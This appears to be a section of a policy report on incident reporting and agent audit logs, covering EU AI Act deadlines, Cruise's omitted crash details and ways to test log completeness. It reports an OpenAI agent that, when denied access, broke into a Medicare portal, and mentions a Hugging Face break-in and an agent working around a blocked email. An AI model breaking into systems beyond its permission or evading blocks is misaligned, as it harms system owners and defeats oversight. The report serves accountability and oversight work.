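Suppose it is March 2028, the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring, and the bank is the provider of its agent because it built the agent itself. An applicant on maternity leave receives €700 a month in salary and €1,500 in maternity pay, which her payslip lists on a separate line. A new version of the payslip reader skips that line. Her monthly repayments of €500 would be 23% of her actual income, but the agent calculates 71% and rejects her application.

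| Day | What the bank does | What the log must be able to answer by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She complains, and an officer confirms the mistake. Software records the time. | Which income did the agent use, and from which line of which document? |
| 1 | The bank sends all payslips with maternity pay to officers and saves a copy of the faulty system. | Which applications did this version of the reader handle? (24,000 in 12 days) |
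| 3 | It counts the people affected. | Which payslips included maternity pay, and which of those applicants did the agent refuse? (180 and 110) |
| 5 | It reruns the 110 refusals with the correct income, and the agent approves 64. | Which inputs, instructions and model version led to each refusal? |
| 6 | The responsible employee sends an initial report. | Which entries are missing, and which figures are still uncertain? |
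| 15 | The legal limit for the first report expires. | All of the above |
| 24 | The bank finds that an older version of the reader had the same fault with one payslip format, and corrects the total from 64 to 95. | The same questions for the past three months |

The bank would probably have to report this fault. EU law on equal treatment in access to services forbids treating women less favourably because of maternity, and Article 73 covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer might argue that an accidental misreading is not discrimination, but with 64 women refused for the same reason, the bank would be taking a risk if it relied on that argument and did not report.

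Banks have a narrower reporting duty under the AI Act than most providers. According to Jones Walker, the Commission's draft guidance says that companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws generally need to report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the Act. DORA, which covers technology failures in finance, is one such law, so the bank would not have to report the €4,000 double payment under Article 73. If the bank classified either fault as a major technology incident, DORA would require it to give a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of the fault.

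The 15 days are an outer limit. Article 73 requires the provider to report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The reruns on day 5 establish that likelihood, so a bank that waited until day 15 to report would be late.

These deadlines affect how the bank has to store its log. If employees can't search it by reader version, they have to open 24,000 applications by hand. At two minutes each, that takes 800 hours, or 20 working days for a team of five. If the log records the reader's version and the type of each payslip line, the search takes minutes.

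Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The bank can still stop the harm on day 1 by sending the affected cases to officers. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

If the bank had bought the agent from a software firm, the firm would have to file the report, but only the bank would have the complaint and perhaps most of the log. The AI Act requires the deployer, here the bank, to inform the provider immediately when it identifies a serious incident. The contract between the bank and the firm should specify who runs each query in the table, and how quickly.

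### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it tried a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When it was denied access to some information there, it broke into the portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) quotes an email from OpenAI saying that the agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The non-public material it accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

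| Stage | Date | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 55 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | About 19 September | 8 |

The agency's systems did not detect the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. OpenAI found it only in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

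Searching past data for incidents is also expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Live monitoring is much faster. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that after OpenAI introduced it, the company told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

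The 29 days between detection and disclosure are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The company then wrote to a public inbox for security tips, because staff saw the breach as a technical matter. Kwon apologised and told the hearing that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

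OpenAI's email was fairly honest. It identified an OpenAI model as the intruder, described what the model had done and offered supporting evidence. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability", when the recipient needed to know from the first line that an AI agent had broken into a government system.

A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But none of the duties in the table clearly covered the breach. It killed nobody, damaged no critical infrastructure, and exposed data that ministers called non-sensitive. Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The breach mattered as a warning of what such agents might do to a more sensitive system. A law that required reports only of completed harm would miss such warnings,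 so an agent's unauthorised access to someone else's system should also trigger a report. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it, seriously injuring her.

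The Cruise taxi's cameras and data logs recorded it dragging the pedestrian after the initial impact. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA in the days after the crash described the impact but omitted the dragging.

In meetings with regulators on 3 October, Cruise staff tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

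California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

NHTSA's order at the time required a first report within a day. Cruise met that deadline, but its report left out the most important fact, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. The investigators needed the recording itself, or a report whose contents Cruise's staff had less freedom to choose. Software could have listed every movement the taxi made from first contact until it finally stopped, and a second employee could have compared the written account with that list before signing it.

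The bank's reports have the same weakness. A report that "some applicants experienced delays due to a document-processing issue" could be literally true of the maternity pay fault, yet it omits the number of refusals and the cause. The bank's template should therefore require both, along with the log queries used to establish them, so that the authority can ask for the queries to be run again.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

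Critics fear that trivial reports will overwhelm authorities. At the lending agent's assumed error rate, about 78 applications a day contain an error. If the bank reported each one, it would file more than 28,000 reports a year, and 50 similar banks would file 1.4 million, more than any authority could read.

The form of a report should vary with the severity of the incident. The bank could report serious incidents individually and minor errors as monthly totals, much as NHTSA's order sets a monthly deadline for less serious crashes. The EU code also lets providers report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treat triage of incident information as one of the main choices in implementing SB 53, but they also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious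 incidents. So far there is better evidence that the government receives too little information than that it receives too much, since the best-known break-in of 2026 fell below California's reporting threshold.

Companies also object that reports could reveal trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. SB 53 addresses this by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. The public gets anonymised summaries, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027 according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. This protects secrets well but tells the public little, because with only a few frontier developers, the state may have to leave out most of the detail to keep a company anonymous. A better compromise would give the authority the full report and the public a short notice with the date, type of system, harm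 and fix. The company could withhold details of a security flaw until it had fixed it.

Self-incrimination is a harder problem, because a developer's report can be used against it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself had disclosed. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state alleges the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. In the United States, the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects people, not companies, so a company cannot refuse to file a mandatory report on that ground, but its lawyers can still advise staff to write down as little as possible.

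Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that lets pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report safety problems. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, does not use the reports against them, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and airlines must report accidents separately.

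A similar system for AI could collect near misses, such as an agent that found a working password but did not use it. The body that receives the reports should have no power to punish. It should protect the employees who report, while the company remains liable for serious harm. If a report gave the company immunity, a developer could run a reckless test and escape liability by reporting it promptly. Courts and regulators could instead reduce penalties for companies that report early and completely, and increase them for companies that file false reports.

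The EU's AI Office has a tool that lets insiders report suspected violations anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Such a channel helps when a company stays silent, and more than 100 people at Cruise could have used one. But because the tool is for reporting violations, an engineer who wants to share an honest mistake may hesitate to use it.

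The last objection is that nobody can compare the resulting counts. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions whether different people can judge consistently when an incident is serious. Public databases have their own definitions. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes a ChatGPT outage, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), although according to the entry the outage did not cause harm as the monitor defines it. A simple count of entries would include it.

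Better monitoring also raises the number of reported incidents. Suppose two banks each have 20 reportable faults a year. One detects 90% of them and reports 18, while the other detects 30% and reports 6. A newspaper that treated fewer reports as better would rank the second bank higher, even though it misses more of its faults.

According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU is trying to align its definitions with the OECD's. This would help with the first difficulty but not the second. To address the second, companies need to state in each report how they found the incident, and to give with each yearly total the number of decisions or tool calls behind it and the share they monitored. Even NHTSA, which has collected crash reports since 2021, warns that its totals do not account for how many vehicles each company operates or how far they drive. The individual reports remain useful without any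 ranking, because another bank can check its own payslip reader for the same fault.

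## Testing whether the record is complete and usable

The bank has a specification, a protected log and people who read it, but it still has to check whether the log is complete and whether a stranger could use it. IEEE 7001's System Transparency Assessment is a procedure for judging a finished system. It records the system's transparency level for each of the standard's five groups, along with the evidence for that level.

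### The robot toy

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the assessment with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear. It recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, talks to children using a chatbot in the cloud, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that the toy kept no event data, which would make accidents nearly impossible to investigate. For the transparency assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that the designers have since added a recorder.

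| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents that covers risks such as addiction and over-trust, and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it starts or wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A certificate under the European standard for electric toys, and descriptions of the system and its validation |
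| Accident investigators | 2 | A data logger |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment that they can obtain |

This check is quick, and a buyer can use it to learn what exists. But it shows accident investigators only that the toy has a logger. The risk assessment listed overheating batteries as a hazard. If overheating also stops the logger, the record will end just before the accident, yet a tester who examined a cool toy would still award level 2.

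A bank could show an inspector a log with millions of entries and not know what was missing. It can learn more by performing known actions and checking that the log records them, comparing the log with other systems' records, and asking an outsider to reconstruct a staged incident from the log.

### Planting known actions

The tester submits invented applications through the ordinary route, keeps a private list of every action they should cause, and then looks for each action in the log. The recorder must not be able to tell these applications from real ones. The program that searches the log should also be independent of the recorder, or both may make the same mistake. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, written by the maker of a log-checking tool, similarly calls for a checker that shares no code with the program that wrote the records.

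Suppose the log misses each action independently with probability p. The chance that it contains all n planted actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the tester plants 300 actions at random and finds them all in the log, the miss rate is below about 1%. At 80,000 events a day, up to 800 entries could still be missing each day. The 3,000 trial calls in the bank's specification lower the limit on the miss rate to about 0.1%. If one of those calls is missing from the log, the limit rises to about 0.16%, or 126 entries a day.

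These limits are averages over all events, so they can be low even if the recorder misses every use of one tool. Suppose the agent has a tool for changing the account that receives a loan, and a programmer forgot to attach the recording code to it. The agent uses the tool 40 times a day, which is 0.05% of its events. If the tester plants actions in proportion to normal use, there is an 86% chance that none of 300 planted actions uses this tool, and a 22% chance that none of 3,000 does. The tester could then correctly report that the log misses fewer than 0.1% of events, even though it misses every change of account.

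The tester should therefore plant actions separately for each tool. If the tester plants 300 actions for each of 12 tools and the record contains them all, the tester can estimate that each tool's miss rate is below about 1%. The list of tools should come from the agent's credentials and network permissions, because the developer's list may omit the same tool as the recorder. Some of the actions should fail, time out or run into a permission check. Others should involve delegation, because a log of one agent's tool calls does not capture messages and handoffs between agents, as the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out.

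Testing a record means checking what each entry contains as well as whether it exists. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separately measure the share of actions that appear in a record and the share of necessary fields that survive for each. A database query logged without its arguments or the data it returned counts towards the first measure but adds little to the second. A high average can still mislead. If each entry needs ten fields and only the approver's name is missing throughout, the log has 90% of its fields, but nobody can use it to decide whether an officer approved a large loan. Nian and colleagues prove that when a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, no number of entries can show whether the system followed it.

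### Comparing the log with other records

Planted actions test only what the tester thought of, so reconciliation uses real ones. The bank compares a day's log with the records of the payment gateway, the mail service and the credit bureau, including amounts and recipients. It has to check in both directions, because a payment in the log but not at the gateway may never have happened, and the recorder missed any payment that appears only at the gateway.

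A mismatch between records can have several explanations. In an invented case from Zhao, a mail gateway lists four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three and passes every cryptographic check. The agent may have sent the fourth email by an unlogged route, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the same account. Determining which happened requires another record that identifies the sender, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program. Giving the agent its own credentials would make the third explanation much less likely.

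Zhao also shows that evidence for a claim works differently from evidence against it. One confirmed payment without a log entry refutes the claim that the log contains every payment, but a thousand payments that match log entries don't prove it unless the gateway's record covers every payment the agent could have made.

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an automated form of reconciliation for agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. Three programs independently record the agent's tool calls, typed commands and file changes. The agent can read these records but not alter them. After each session, another program compares them with the agent's account and calculates a score from 0 to 1. The comparison can reveal, for example, that an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request specified Ashburn. A tester who checked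 only for an entry about the search would miss this discrepancy.

The method has not yet been tested widely. Its recorders also run alongside the agent, so the bank would still need the gateway's record to know whether a payment went through.

Some actions, such as saving a note in the agent's own memory, leave no second record. The tester can plant such actions but can't reconcile the real ones, and should report them as unreconciled instead of counting them as correct. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models and agents, similarly withholds the affected scores when a record does not cover tool calls, instead of scoring the agent as if it had made none.

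### Reconstructing a staged incident

A complete log may still be unusable. To test whether a log is usable, two of the bank's engineers could introduce a fault into a trial copy of the lending system, run 2,000 invented applications through it and seal a description of what they did. An investigator who did not build the system would then get the log, the provider's instructions and the access a real investigator would have.

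The investigator has four hours to establish what went wrong, when it began, which applicants it affected and what the bank should stop. The limit is short because the bank may have only 24 hours to notify its regulator of a major technology failure. An observer records how long each step takes. If the investigator spends 90 minutes waiting for access to the payslips and another 40 finding out what "document check: 2" means, the bank has found two defects that neither planting nor reconciliation would reveal.

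Finding the right cause of a fault does not show that the record was complete. Dai and colleagues had readers examine records of agents' work, and the readers could name the fault in up to 90% of runs. But the two readers that named it most often could not tell what the software had left out of the record.

Some of the staged incidents should therefore have no solution. The engineers might delete the document agent's entries, so that the correct answer is that the cause can't be determined from the log. An investigator who confidently names a cause has failed. Zhao proposes a similar trial, in which testers plant violations, delete some of the evidence and sign the shortened log again. They would count the correct verdicts, the correct findings of insufficient evidence and the false accusations, and time each check. Nobody has yet reported running this trial.

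A single exercise is weak evidence about the log, because the investigator may be unusually good or the fault unusually easy to find. If investigators solve nine of ten staged incidents, their true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. If an investigator fails, a second should try the same incident, which helps to show whether the problem lay in the log or the first investigator.

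### Common faults

| Fault | How it might show for the lending agent | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing results | The log holds 1,400 payment requests but only 1,385 results | Look up the other 15 at the gateway |
| Broken parent links | An entry names a parent that is not in the log, so one application splits into two trees | Search for every entry whose parent is missing |
| Clock drift | Replies appear before the requests that caused them, by a growing margin | Estimate the difference between the clocks every hour |
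| Lost sub-agents | A delegation has no entries beneath it | Compare the model provider's bill, for example 20,400 calls, with the 20,000 in the log |
| Silent loss under load | Applications average 40 entries at night but 37 at noon | Plant actions at the busiest hour |
| Unlabelled version changes | Refusals rise overnight from 30% to 36%, but the version field stays the same | Rerun the same 100 old applications every day |

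Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Applications at noon may be shorter, and a rise in refusals may come from a change in the applicants, so the bank needs the third column as well as the second. The bank cannot detect the loss at noon from sequence numbers if the entries disappear before the recorder numbers them.

The bank should look for version changes in more than the model. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that auditors see the versions of the model, the policies and the harness, which is the software that runs the agent. A harness update could change how many times the agent retries a payment, even if the model stays the same.

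Missing retries are harder to notice because a log without them looks tidy. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. Logging the start and end of each phase would help distinguish a phase that never happened from one that wasn't recorded, but Nian and colleagues consider this an open measurement problem.

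If a sub-agent's entries are gone, investigators may recover a little from its output. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent generates. In its main tests, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When testers stripped out all the agents' identifiers, its success at naming the agent fell to between 21% and 25%. The method is a last resort, and it can't show which tools the sub-agent used.

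### How transparent deployed agents are

The best survey of agents in use is still the 2025 index by Staufer and colleagues, which describes 30 products as they were on 31 December 2025. The researchers selected these from 95 candidates, keeping widely used, general-purpose agents. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other researcher reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% responded at all, and just four made substantive comments.

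| Finding | Count |
|---|---|
| Fields with no public information | 227 of 1,350 |
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |
| Agents with detailed action traces and visible reasoning | 10 of 30 |
| Agents with summarised reasoning but no detailed tool traces | 6 of 30 |
| Agents with no published results from internal safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on testing by third parties | 23 of 30 |
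| Agents with documented third-party testing | 3 of 30 |

Disclosure was worst for some of the most autonomous products, whose actions the fewest people see. Safety information was missing in 44% of fields for chat agents, 60% for browser agents and 66% for the platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The website of the AI Agent Index (2025) places chat agents at autonomy levels 1 to 3, browser agents at levels 4 and 5, and business agents at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. The pattern may be due more to the companies than to autonomy, since the large model developers published the most and many of them sell chat agents.

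Because the index relies on public information, it shows only that the ten agents have detailed traces, which is a presence check much like RoboTED's. Nobody planted known actions to test whether the traces recorded them all.

Nian and colleagues report that an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not examine any logs.

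### Who may check from outside

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California will have a registry of auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

None of these arrangements tests the logs by itself. A company can use a registry to find an auditor, but what the auditor examines depends on the auditor's instructions. An annual audit might rely on policies, certificates and interviews unless its scope includes the log. If a company keeps its logs for only six months, an auditor who arrives in January can't examine any from the previous spring. Embedded evaluators are the most likely to see logs because they work where the logs are, but they need a right to choose which records they see. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research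 could reconcile the agents' transcripts with the message board only because OpenAI gave them both sets of records.

Zhao's advice to auditors and buyers would make any of these arrangements more useful. Before anyone opens the log, the two sides should agree on the exact claim, the period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes each record, and what result would count against the claim. Buyers should also ask whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain those records. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor should report the claim as undecidable and name the record.

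The published result should be equally specific. *When Agents Act Unwatched* objects to the word "verified" on its own and asks for a statement of who checked, what evidence they used, how separate they were from whoever acted, and what rule determined when to stop checking. For the lending agent, a useful statement might read: "In March an outside auditor planted 3,600 actions, 300 for each of 12 tools, and found 3,599 in the log. The missing entry was a payment that timed out. All 43,000 payments at the gateway matched the log. The auditor could not obtain the credit bureau's own records."
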